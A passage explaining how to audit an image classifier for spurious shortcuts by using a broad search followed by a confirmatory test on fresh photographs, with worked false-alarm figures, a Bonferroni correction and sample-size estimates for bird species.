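| Stage | Real shortcuts reported | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search at 5% | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| Fresh test of those 725 concepts at 5% | 192 | 24 | 89% |
| Fresh test with a Bonferroni correction | 192 | 0.03 | Nearly 100% |

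The last row requires about three times as many images per test as the second, because a stricter test needs more data to detect the same effect. Both versions of the fresh test still miss 108 of the 300 shortcuts.

Neuhaus and colleagues came close to this design. For 100 of their features, they collected 75 new photographs that showed the feature without the object. They measured how often a network gave a real photograph of the class a higher score than one of these. The average was 63% for the network used in the search, where 50% is chance, and about 92% for some networks first trained on larger datasets. However, they kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified. These photographs prove that the failures exist and are useful for comparing other networks, but they can't be used to measure how often a feeder without a hummingbird causes a mistake. That would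 require choosing the photographs before running the classifier.

With 60 photographs for each of ten species, the group would need 600 new pictures instead of 12,000. If it tests two concepts per species, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which is still realistic. Most of the effort would go into fieldwork, because the group needs photographs of coots on lawns and herons away from reeds.

Fresh photographs remove the effect of luck, but not errors that both stages share. If the same faulty water vector guides the search and the test, the second result will confirm the first. Shortcuts that the search can't detect, such as a faint watermark, reach the second stage only if one of the random species happens to have such a shortcut and the auditors test for it.

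The random species therefore also serve as a check on the search. If the group audits five random species that the search did not flag and finds no shortcuts, up to 45% of the unflagged species could still have one. To bring that limit below 10%, it would have to audit 29 such species and find no shortcuts.
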